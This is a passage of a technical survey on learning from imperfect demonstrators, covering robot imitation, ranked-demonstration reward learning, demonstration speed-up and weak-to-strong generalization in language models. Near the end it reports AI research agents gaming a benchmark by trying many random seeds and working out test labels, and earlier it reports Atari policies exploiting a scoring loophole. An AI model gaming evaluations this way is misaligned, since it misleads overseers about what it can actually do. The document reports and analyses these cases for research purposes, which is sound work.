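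*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way small modeling errors can do damage. People may value a state partly because of what it leads to. The owner of a wheeled robot, for example, might rate being on the ramp highly because the door is at the top. If the reward model treats being on the ramp as a goal in itself, a legged learner could go there for no reason. The paper proves that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to a very bad policy, but the proof uses one constructed example and doesn't show how often the problem arises.

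### Assumptions that would settle the question

Behavior alone can't distinguish a demonstrator's limits from its preferences, so the observer has to add assumptions. Each assumption helps with a different part of the problem and causes a different mistake if it is false.

| Assumption | What it settles | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator pursues its goals fairly well | Excludes the negated reward | Regular mistakes look like goals |
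| It plans the same way in every task, and the observer knows its goals in some of them | How it plans, including its biases | The observer corrects mistakes that the demonstrator isn't making |
| The observer knows what its body can do | Which options it rejected and which it never had | An inability looks like a dislike, or a dislike like an inability |
| No penalty exceeds a known maximum | Whether it can't climb or won't, given a long enough ramp | The learner climbs stairs that the demonstrator had good reason to avoid |
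| The same few features determine the reward everywhere | What it would think of options it never had, if their features occur elsewhere | The learner applies a preference where it doesn't belong |

We can learn whether a wheeled robot would mind stairs only under the last assumption in the table. Suppose the robot takes ten extra steps to avoid a bumpy path. If it dislikes bumps because they shake its cargo, it would probably dislike stairs too. But if it dislikes them only because its wheels get stuck, a legged learner that inferred a dislike of stairs from this would avoid them for no reason.

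Demonstrators with different bodies can also supply the missing information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from demonstrators with sufficiently different dynamics can transfer to new dynamics, even if the data don't fully determine the reward.

The safest assumption depends on which mistake is worse. With a possible penalty of 100, a learner that wrongly treats an inability as a dislike loses 4 steps, while one that makes the opposite mistake loses 96. But for the person who spills coffee because of an awkward joystick, mistaking the limit for a preference is worse, because the robot would then keep spilling coffee on purpose.

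## Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that copies a demonstration perfectly does as well as the demonstrator. To do better, it needs information that no single demonstration contains. It might get this by comparing several attempts, learning which were better, finding out what slowed the demonstrator down, or practicing to see what works.

### Averaging out mistakes

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) combined several flights of a remote-controlled helicopter, each flawed in a different way, to work out what the pilot had been trying to do. The pilot flew flips, rolls and "tic-tocs", in which the helicopter rocks back and forth with its tail pointing at the ground.

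Averaging the recorded positions at each moment wouldn't work, because the flights ran at different speeds and the average path might be one that no helicopter could fly. Instead, Coates and colleagues assume that there is a hidden intended trajectory *z*, and that the *j*th recorded state of a flight is

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + δⱼ + noise

Here τ(j) is the matching moment in the intended trajectory, and δ is a slow drift specific to that flight. The intended trajectory must also obey a model of the helicopter's dynamics. The program repeatedly aligns the flights in time and re-estimates the trajectory.

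The noise term treats the pilot's errors as independent, so they tend to cancel out when flights are averaged, but averaging does not remove an error that every flight shares. If the independent errors have a typical size of σ and the shared error is *b*, the average of *n* flights has a typical error of √(b² + σ²/n). With σ = 2 meters and no shared error, averaging four flights reduces the typical error to 1 meter. If the pilot also loses 3 meters of height on every flight, the typical error is 3.2 meters after four flights and still about 3 meters after a hundred.

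Drift is an intermediate case because a helicopter that has wandered north stays north for a while, so its errors at successive moments are not independent. The drift term accounts for wandering that differs between flights. To correct the wandering that the flights share, the researchers added advice of the kind a novice pilot might get, based on knowledge of the maneuvers rather than on the recordings. For example, a flip should stay in one place, and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

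The computer flew the inferred tic-toc on its first attempt, after repeatedly failing with a trajectory written by hand. Coates and colleagues report that it outperformed the pilot on every maneuver, though they illustrate this with flight paths instead of a score. Some of the improvement probably came from control, since a computer that replans 20 times a second can hold a path more steadily than a person. During a full aerobatic show, the typical position error fell from 3.29 to 1.75 meters after the program updated its dynamics model with data from its own flights, so this second improvement came from practice rather than from averaging demonstrations.

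The pilot and the computer flew the same helicopter, so the method had to correct for imprecise flying but not for a difference in bodies. Averaging can't correct a limit that affects every demonstration. For example, if a wheeled robot always has to use a ramp, the average of ten of its demonstrations will still use the ramp.

### Learning what made some attempts better

Rankings can point beyond the best demonstration. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), a method called T-REX learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward r̂(s), so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If R̂(τ) is the total for trajectory τ, the loss is

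L = −Σ log( exp R̂(τⱼ) / (exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)) ), summing over pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ

The fraction is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If the better demonstration has a total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, the fraction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

The learner then trains on this reward with reinforcement learning. T-REX needs no recorded actions. Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs to compare, so it gets more training examples by comparing short excerpts. In most of the Atari games it was tested on, the excerpt from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the excerpt from the worse one, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

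Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, whereas T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. The new information therefore comes from whoever ranks the demonstrations.

D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), makes its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator's behavior, then replaces a growing share of the actions with random ones (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for the Atari games). D-REX ranks the less noisy runs higher and passes the ranking to T-REX. The ranking is informative because noise probably makes good behavior rarer and bad behavior more common.

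D-REX's ranking assumes that the demonstrator was at least trying to do the task, so random actions make performance worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

A difference in bodies could also cause D-REX to learn the wrong reward. Suppose a legged learner clones a demonstration that uses a ramp, although the stairs are a better route for it. The learner will reach the stairs mainly when noise pushes it off course, so stairs will appear mostly in low-ranked runs. D-REX may then learn to penalize taking the stairs.

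### When improvement is guaranteed

The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which a learner must beat the average demonstration. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner is certain to do better if

J* − J_demo > ε_Φ + 2ε_R / (1 − γ)

J* is the best achievable expected return under the true reward, and J_demo is the demonstrations' average return. ε_R is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. ε_Φ measures how far the learner's behavior is from the best behavior. It is the largest difference between the two in the discounted total of any one feature.

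This condition therefore requires the demonstrator to have enough room for improvement to outweigh the learner's errors. With γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Φ = 1, the demonstrator must fall short of the best return by more than 3. With γ = 0.99, it must fall short by more than 21, because the same reward error can add up over a longer horizon. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may outperform the demonstrator even when it isn't met.

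The proof requires the demonstrator and learner to share a state space, but not actions or dynamics. A more capable body raises J*, which makes the condition easier to meet. A legged learner has room to improve on a ramp demonstration, but a wheeled learner shown the best possible ramp route does not. However, ε_R covers every state, including the stairs that nobody demonstrated, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the learned reward is accurate there.

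### Scores, failures and a loophole

Both papers tested their methods on Atari games, using recordings of partly trained programs as demonstrations. In the main T-REX experiments, the true scores determined the ranking of the demonstrations. The two methods used different demonstrations, so the table compares each method with the best demonstration it was given.

| Game | Best shown to T-REX | T-REX | Best shown to D-REX | D-REX |
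|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Each method beat its best demonstration in all but one of its games. But the scores come from the best of three training runs, which inflates both methods' results, and the demonstrations were poor, so there was plenty of room to improve on them.

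The huge Q*bert scores are weak evidence that either method learned the demonstrator's goal. T-REX's learned reward matched the true score poorly in this game, but its policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favored long games without a clear winner, although its policy still scored slightly better than the demonstrations.

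Trained on demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Like Hero, these two games involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

T-REX tolerates some errors in the ranking. When paid online workers compared the original demonstrations, it still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where only 59% of the workers' judgments were correct, its score fell from 587 to almost zero. In simulated robot tasks, ranking a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest usually worked about as well as ranking them by true performance, so a record of a novice improving may be enough for T-REX to learn from.

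One of those tasks suggests a limit to extrapolation. T-REX learned to make the two-legged HalfCheetah crawl faster than it did in the demonstrations, which showed only early attempts at crawling. It covered 47 units of distance, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration and 199 for a program trained on the true reward. T-REX improved the demonstrated style of movement but did not find the much better one that the same body allowed.

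### When the trend reverses

A learned reward can rank every demonstration correctly and still lead the learner to perform badly. Suppose a robot carries soup, and its true score at speed *v* km/h is 10v − v², because going faster saves time but eventually spills too much. Three demonstrations at 1, 2 and 3 km/h score 9, 16 and 21. A learned reward equal to the speed ranks them correctly, but it keeps rising above 5 km/h, where the true score starts to fall.

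| Learner's top speed | True score at that speed |
|---|---|
| 4 km/h | 24 |
| 5 km/h | 25 |
| 7 km/h | 21 |
| 10 km/h | 0 |

A learner that can reach 4 or 5 km/h beats every demonstration, but one that can reach 10 km/h does worse than all of them. The extra capability hurts because it takes the learner further from the data. This is also a concern for language models trained by weaker supervisors. A demonstration at 9 km/h would score 9, and ranking it below the one at 2 km/h would show the learner that faster isn't always better. A failed attempt can therefore be more useful here than another good one.

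*Imitating the Imperfect* also criticizes both methods for keeping the learned reward fixed while practice takes the learner into new states.

### Running a skill faster than anyone showed it

Sometimes engineers already know what held the demonstrator back. People who operate a robot remotely move slowly because the interface is awkward. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that even operators with over 100 hours of experience couldn't move the robot's arms as fluently as their own. The researchers attribute this to blocked views, the lack of touch, delays in the equipment and the difference between human and robot bodies.

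A cloned policy inherits this pace. Training it on only the fastest recordings makes it only slightly faster. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), a policy trained on recordings 1.5 times as fast as average ran just 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the recordings.

Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *VOLT*, found that shortening the recordings before training worked better than simply skipping some of the policy's actions when the robot runs. Skipping actions made the robot miss crucial movements, such as lining up its gripper behind a cup before pushing it. It also made the camera images change more between decisions than they had in training.

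Either way, the engineer assumes that the slowness is a limit of the interface and not part of the skill. That is reasonable for an arm crossing empty space, but a person carrying a full cup of water may be moving slowly on purpose. Most of these methods therefore need a way to decide where speed is safe, and they use different evidence:

- **Gripper changes and complex motion.** Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Faster-than-Demonstration Execution of Imitation Learning Policies*, slow the robot when its gripper is about to open or close, or when the path is complicated. They also use a more precise controller and never run the robot faster than the policy can supply new actions.
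- **Variation between actions.** DemoSpeedup trains an ordinary policy first and samples many actions from it at each moment. If the actions are nearly identical, it assumes that the task needs precision. If they vary widely, it speeds up that part of the recording.
- **The meaning of the scene.** VOLT has a vision-language model watch the whole video and mark the parts that need care. This could catch the full cup of water, which an arm may carry along a simple path with its gripper closed.
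- **A faster demonstrator.** *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* learns a natural pace from people using handheld grippers and applies it to remote-control recordings. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) takes the pace of each phase from people doing the same task themselves.

### What the extra speed costs

In simulation, Arachchige and colleagues' robot moved a can 3.2 times as fast as in the demonstrations. It succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 97% for an ordinary policy at normal speed. On a task that needed more precision, it was only 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrations. On seven real-robot tasks, the speed-ups ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 times, but success over ten trials per task ranged from 100% at baking to 40% at stacking cups and 30% at folding cloth. The only comparison on real robots was with a naively sped-up policy, so these tests don't show how much the extra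 speed reduced reliability. Going faster also changes how objects move. In simulation, the robot sometimes threw the can out of its workspace.

DemoSpeedup's real-robot tests did include a comparison with the original speed. Across five tasks and two kinds of policy, it cut average completion times by 36% to 64%, while total successes rose from 176 to 203 in 320 trials. Guo and colleagues suggest that shorter recordings leave fewer decisions over which errors can compound. Speed mattered most when they made a conveyor belt run twice as fast. The original version of one policy was too slow to keep up and succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, while the faster version succeeded in 27.

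Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.57 times with similar success rates. But *RePace* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports smaller gains from tests of several methods on the same real arm. The table combines three tasks with 32 trials each. The speed-ups are based on average times in successful trials.

| Method | Successes in 96 trials | Speed-up, by task |
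|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 69 | 1 |
| Uniform acceleration | 61 | 1.34 to 1.56 |
| DemoSpeedup | 58 | 1.14 to 1.30 |
| VOLT | 56 | 1.17 to 1.32 |
| RePace | 65 | 1.61 to 1.94 |

Every method had fewer successes than the original policy, and the two earlier selective methods did no better than speeding everything up equally. The differences in success between the accelerated policies could easily be due to chance. The differences in speed are more informative, although a team testing its own method may tune it more carefully than the methods it is compared with.

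### The controller's limit

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, argue that the earlier methods look for the wrong thing. The simulated arm in their paper can move at most 5 cm along each axis per command. Two successive 2 cm commands can merge into one of 4 cm, but if two 3 cm commands merge into one of 6 cm, the arm will move only 5 cm. A policy trained on that merged command learns to rely on a movement the arm can't make.

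They merge commands only while the total stays within the limit. The information about where speed is safe then comes from the robot's controller and the slack that the operator left. With at most two commands per merge, they got these success rates in simulation:

| Task | Original speed | Everything 2× faster | Within the limit | Speed-up of recordings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92% | 60% | 96% | 1.25 |
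| Fitting a square nut | 62% | 64% | 76% | 1.49 |
| Hanging a tool | 16% | 0% | 24% | 1.51 |

For the can, doubling the speed barely saved time, since successful attempts averaged 83 steps compared with 92 for the limited version.

Li and colleagues also tried speeding up the parts where actions vary most, as DemoSpeedup recommends. This did worse than their own rule because, they explain, those parts often contain movements that are already too fast to speed up further. This need not contradict DemoSpeedup's results on real robots, where the operators were very slow and almost every part may have had room to be sped up. Guo and colleagues also say that their method needs a precise controller.

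The controller limit is only part of the explanation. Versions of the can recordings with the same overall speed and share of impossible commands differed in success by up to nine points, depending on where those commands occurred. When Li and colleagues applied their rule to a pretrained policy that works from camera images, success fell from 87% to 71%. They have not tested the rule on a real robot.

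A controller limit also can't show why a person moved slowly. The arm may be able to carry a full cup at top speed, but the water will spill. And since all these methods roughly keep the demonstrated path, a legged robot would still take the ramp, only faster.

### Practicing after imitation

A learner can also start from an imitated policy and improve by trial and error. It gains new information by seeing which of its own attempts succeed. Demonstrations make this practical because a policy that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. In 50 attempts, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time will average ten successes, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance of none.

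Practice can improve a policy quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of policies that turn images and instructions into robot actions, describes a method, DSRL, that raised one such policy's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100% with 10,000 samples of practice.

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The robot was rewarded partly for actions that fit the predictions of a world model, which predicts what the robot's camera will see. Successful attempts also became faster on average. On one task, the median time hardly changed, so the gain there came from fewer long, hesitant attempts. The times cover only successful attempts, so the averages before and after practice come from different sets of attempts.

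Rewarding only success doesn't favor speed, because a slow success earns as much as a fast one. Discounting later rewards does favor it. With γ = 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and one after 50 steps is worth 0.61. *SpeedTuning* (2026) rewards speed directly. It adds a second policy on top of the imitated one and trains it by reinforcement learning to choose how fast to carry out each group of actions. The robot can then learn by trial where it can safely move fast, instead of relying on a rule about grippers or variation. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues object that learning speed this way typically takes millions of interactions, which is impractical for most real robots.

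Like progress rewards, outcome rewards can omit things the demonstrator cared about. Practice also improves only the behaviors the learner tries. For example, if a legged robot has cloned the ramp route and has a 5% chance of choosing the stairs each time it chooses a move, it will climb three stairs in a row about once in 8,000 attempts. The demonstration helped the robot reach the door, but it also makes the robot unlikely to find the shorter route. The robot may therefore need deliberate exploration or a reward for partial progress up the stairs.

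## Weaker humans teaching more capable AI systems

People also teach AI systems that have no body. Developers first train a language model, a program that predicts text, on a huge collection of human writing (pretraining). They then adjust it with smaller sets of human demonstrations and ratings (finetuning). They usually use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, much as T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. They then train the language model to score well on that reward.

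This works as long as people can recognize a good answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether such a program does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

When humans teach a more capable AI system, they are limited by their knowledge, attention or reasoning, and the system can easily copy these limits. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned from both correct answers and popular mistakes, so for many questions it can represent both the right answer and the answer a person would give. A correct rating fits both, but a mistaken one fits only the human answer, so the ratings favor a model that predicts what people would say.

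### A small model in the human's place

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, replaced the human teacher with a small model. They finetuned it on true labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned a much larger model on those labels. They also finetuned the large model on true labels to get a ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

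If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the learner is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 75%. A learner that copied all of its teacher's answers would also be right 60% of the time, for a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and reward modeling with data used to train ChatGPT.

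| Task | PGR from ordinary finetuning | What helped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even for very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest learners | A confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Teaching through models of intermediate size | Higher, especially for large learners |
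| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations | 10 to 20 points higher |

The learners almost always outperformed their teachers, but the results were worst for reward modeling, the task most similar to how developers train real assistants. In chess, some large models taught by much weaker ones did worse than the same models without finetuning.

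The learners also picked up their teachers' mistakes. When the gap was wide, accuracy often peaked early in training and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping training at that peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding it requires true labels.

The confidence loss reduces this copying by letting the learner disagree with its teacher. Let *f* be the learner's probability that a statement is true, f_w the teacher's, and f̂ the learner's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Training then minimizes

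L = CE( f, (1 − α) f_w + α f̂ )

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when *f* equals the target on the right. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the learner gives it 90%. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest learners, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 83%. Ordinary finetuning would pull the learner toward 30%. The same formula strengthens the learner's own confident mistakes, so it helps only if the learner is usually right when the two disagree. When the teacher and learner were close in size, it did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning.

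Burns and colleagues give two reasons why these results may be too optimistic about human teachers. Their large models had not been trained to predict small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting people. Larger learners copied fewer of their teachers' errors in the experiments, but that trend may not hold for errors the learner has seen many times in human writing.

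The other reason is that pretraining had probably exposed the large models to good human answers to similar questions. Nobody has written down answers that are beyond people, so a model's knowledge of them may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a stronger vision model that had never seen a classification label. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet.

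### Which errors the learner inherits

Training rewards the learner for matching its teacher, so it is not obvious why it should do better. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a learner that can represent only certain functions and picks the one closest to the teacher's labels. Its squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖²

where *e* is the teacher's error, P*e* is the part of that error the learner can represent, and A is the error the learner would have even with perfect labels. The learner filters out the rest of *e* because it has no way to express it.

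Suppose a learner's squared error is 2 plus whatever part of its teacher's squared error it can represent, and the teacher's squared error is 5. If the learner can represent only 1 of those 5 units, its error is 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent 4 of them, its error is 6, which is higher. Li and Cai construct a pair of cases with these totals, so a teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful its labels are.

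In the formula, giving a learner richer representations lowers A but also makes the learner absorb more of the human teacher's error. A learner that could represent everything would have A = 0 and would copy the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues likewise expect ordinary finetuning on unlimited labels to produce perfect imitation of the teacher.

Something therefore has to keep the learner from fitting its teacher too closely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages the learner has in earlier theories: greater capacity, different or stronger regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions), or training that stops before it has learned the teacher's errors.

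Random errors are easier to remove than gaps in the teacher's knowledge. According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), if the teacher's error comes mainly from chance variation in its training sample, the learner's error can always fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a learner can filter out such noise but is still limited by what its teacher is structurally unable to represent.

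Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, describe conditions under which the learner's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the learner's to about a hundredth. This scaling matches a known lower bound. Under other conditions, they find that the learner improves on its teacher by less or not at all. These theories cover much simpler models than the language models people talk to, so they explain how a learner can outperform its teacher but can't predict whether a particular language model will.

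Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ but not what errors they share. Li and Cai describe two teachers and two possible truths that would produce identical unlabeled data. Under one truth, a learner taught by the first teacher outperforms that teacher, and under the other it does worse. The best mixture of the two teachers gives the first a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can show which case is real, but a modest number of verified labels can.

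### Choosing which labels to trust

Recent methods use verified labels in this way. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate from a teacher model's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the learner receives only the highest-scoring ones. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests for a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a learner with 14 billion.

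| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% |
| Learner before finetuning | 79.4% |
| Learner, random selection of the teacher's labels | 86.0% |
| Learner, trusted labels | 87.1% |
| Learner, true labels | 87.0% |

Across eight combinations of teacher and learner, the trusted labels did about as well as true labels in five, significantly worse in two and significantly better in one.

Applied to the second row, with this teacher as the weak baseline, Burns and colleagues' formula would give the learner a PGR of 78% before any finetuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained learner, which gives 87% for the random selection and 101% for the trusted labels. Either way, the learner already had most of its advantage over the teacher before finetuning.

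Trust scores transferred well between tests with the same format but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A team using them would therefore need verified answers to fairly similar questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to use the teacher's labels only for questions the learner doesn't already seem able to answer.

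The largest reported gain came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The newsletter Import AI covered the result in April 2026.

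One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, closely resembles the joint inference of goals and limits. It estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of question, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. The probability that A is better then falls to 61% if the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions, and to 21% if the teacher is right 90% of the time.

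The 0.97 probably overstates what a new user should expect. The agents could submit unlimited solutions and see each score, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds or working out individual test labels. Tests on other data are more informative. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, while a second worked for mathematics but failed for code. When Wen and colleagues tried the method that models the teacher's errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using their company's production system, it gained 0.5 points, which could be noise. The agents' scores also depended on true labels, which nobody has for questions beyond human ability.

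### Outplaying every player in the data

A learner may not need to start out more capable than its teachers if it has many of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on records of online chess games. The models received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model trained only on games by players below a certain rating.

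Imitation alone can't beat the best of these players. A model that imitates the group perfectly chooses each move as often as the group does, so its expected result is the group's average. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the model's temperature can improve on this. Temperature, *T*, is a language model setting that usually makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to p^(1/T), where *p* is the option's learned probability. At T = 1 the model follows the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most common option, which amounts to a majority vote.

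Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move. In one group, the rest split evenly among six different blunders. In the other, they all fall for the same trap. A model trained on each group would find the best move this often:

| Temperature | Players blunder differently | Players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature removes errors that vary from player to player, but it makes a shared error worse than it was in a typical player. Averaging helicopter flights has the same problem when all the flights lose height.

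At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

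Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because better players make more similar choices. Better players' moves did vary less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there were only three groups of players. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

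In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated experts' statements about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may fail. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers then supply most of the statements about law. In one experiment with enough experts who kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. But the experts' false beliefs were still random, so the experiment doesn't show how much specialization is needed to outweigh a popular misconception.

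The hardest test required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Combining facts goes beyond removing errors, but every fact the model combined still came from one of its teachers.

### Bodily limits and cognitive limits

The robot methods only partly apply to language models. A feasibility score doesn't help, because a language model can write any answer a person can, so every demonstration would get a perfect score, as the ramp did for the legged robot. The trust score also filters training data, but it estimates whether an answer is right. It is therefore closer to Cao and Sadigh's optimality score, and both depend on outside information about quality.

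Reasoning about choice sets does apply here. Suppose a reviewer prefers a neat program with a hidden bug to a plainer one that works. Neatness adds 1 to a program's value for the reviewer, and the bug subtracts either 0 or 4. A reward model starts with equal probability on 0 and 4 and uses β = 1. If it assumes that the reviewer noticed the bug, its probability that the reviewer doesn't mind bugs rises to 94%. If it accounts for the fact that the reviewer couldn't have noticed, that probability stays at 50%. Unlike a wheeled robot facing stairs, the reviewer could have picked the other option, the working program, but couldn't have picked it because it worked.

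It is hard to know what the reviewer could notice. Jonnavittula and Losey could generate clumsier versions of a joystick path because they knew roughly how a joystick limits people, but there is no comparable method for listing the bugs that a particular reviewer would miss when tired. Burns and colleagues class weak-to-strong learning as an especially hard case of correcting for bias, because the bias is unknown and the errors depend on the question.

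| | Bodily limit | Cognitive limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can the learner reproduce what the teacher did? | Often not | Nearly always |
| Can an engineer find the limit by inspection? | Often, from the joints, motors or controls | Rarely |
| When does it change? | With damage, load or a new controller | With the topic, the time available and the teacher's attention |
| When do more teachers help? | If their bodies differ | If their mistakes differ |

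Developers can often relax a reviewer's cognitive limits by providing another hour, a set of automatic tests or a specialist's help. If the reviewer then switches to the working program, the first choice reflected a limit. If not, the reviewer may care more about neatness, or the bug may still be hidden. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so deliberately relaxing these limits may be more useful than collecting more ordinary ratings.

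### Knowing the answer and giving the human one

One optimistic view is that strong models can already do most of these tasks and only need to be prompted. The teacher would then only have to indicate which task to do, which is much easier than doing it well. Burns and colleagues found some support for this view. Prompting their largest models with five correctly labeled examples often worked about as well as finetuning.

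Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed the teacher. Their method searches for a set of labels *y* for the questions *x* that maximizes

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea, such as whether a solution is correct. The second part rules out some useless sets of labels. Labeling everything "true" would make the labels very predictable, but two different answers to one sum can't both be true.

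Finetuning on these labels worked as well as finetuning on true labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking mathematics. It worked better than finetuning on human labels for judging which chatbot answers were more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also tested their method on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models are much better than people. The method reached 80% accuracy, as high as with true labels, while people reached about 60%.

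Prompting the model with human labels did worse than this, in one of the few direct comparisons that involve human teachers and a more capable learner. However, the prompts used only 48 human-labeled examples, and those labels were right just 54% of the time, so they contained almost no information. The result doesn't show what would happen with thousands of labels from people who are usually right but make the same few kinds of mistakes.

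The method fails when the model can't know what someone wants without a demonstration, however much it knows about the subject. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and their method did no better than chance at picking that person's favorites.

The pessimistic view is that models will learn to predict what people would say, including their errors. A set of labels that matches popular belief can be just as coherent as one that matches the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods of this general kind can find the truth when something else is more prominent. In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem, and accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen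 at random. In another, most methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the model was asked which were factually correct.

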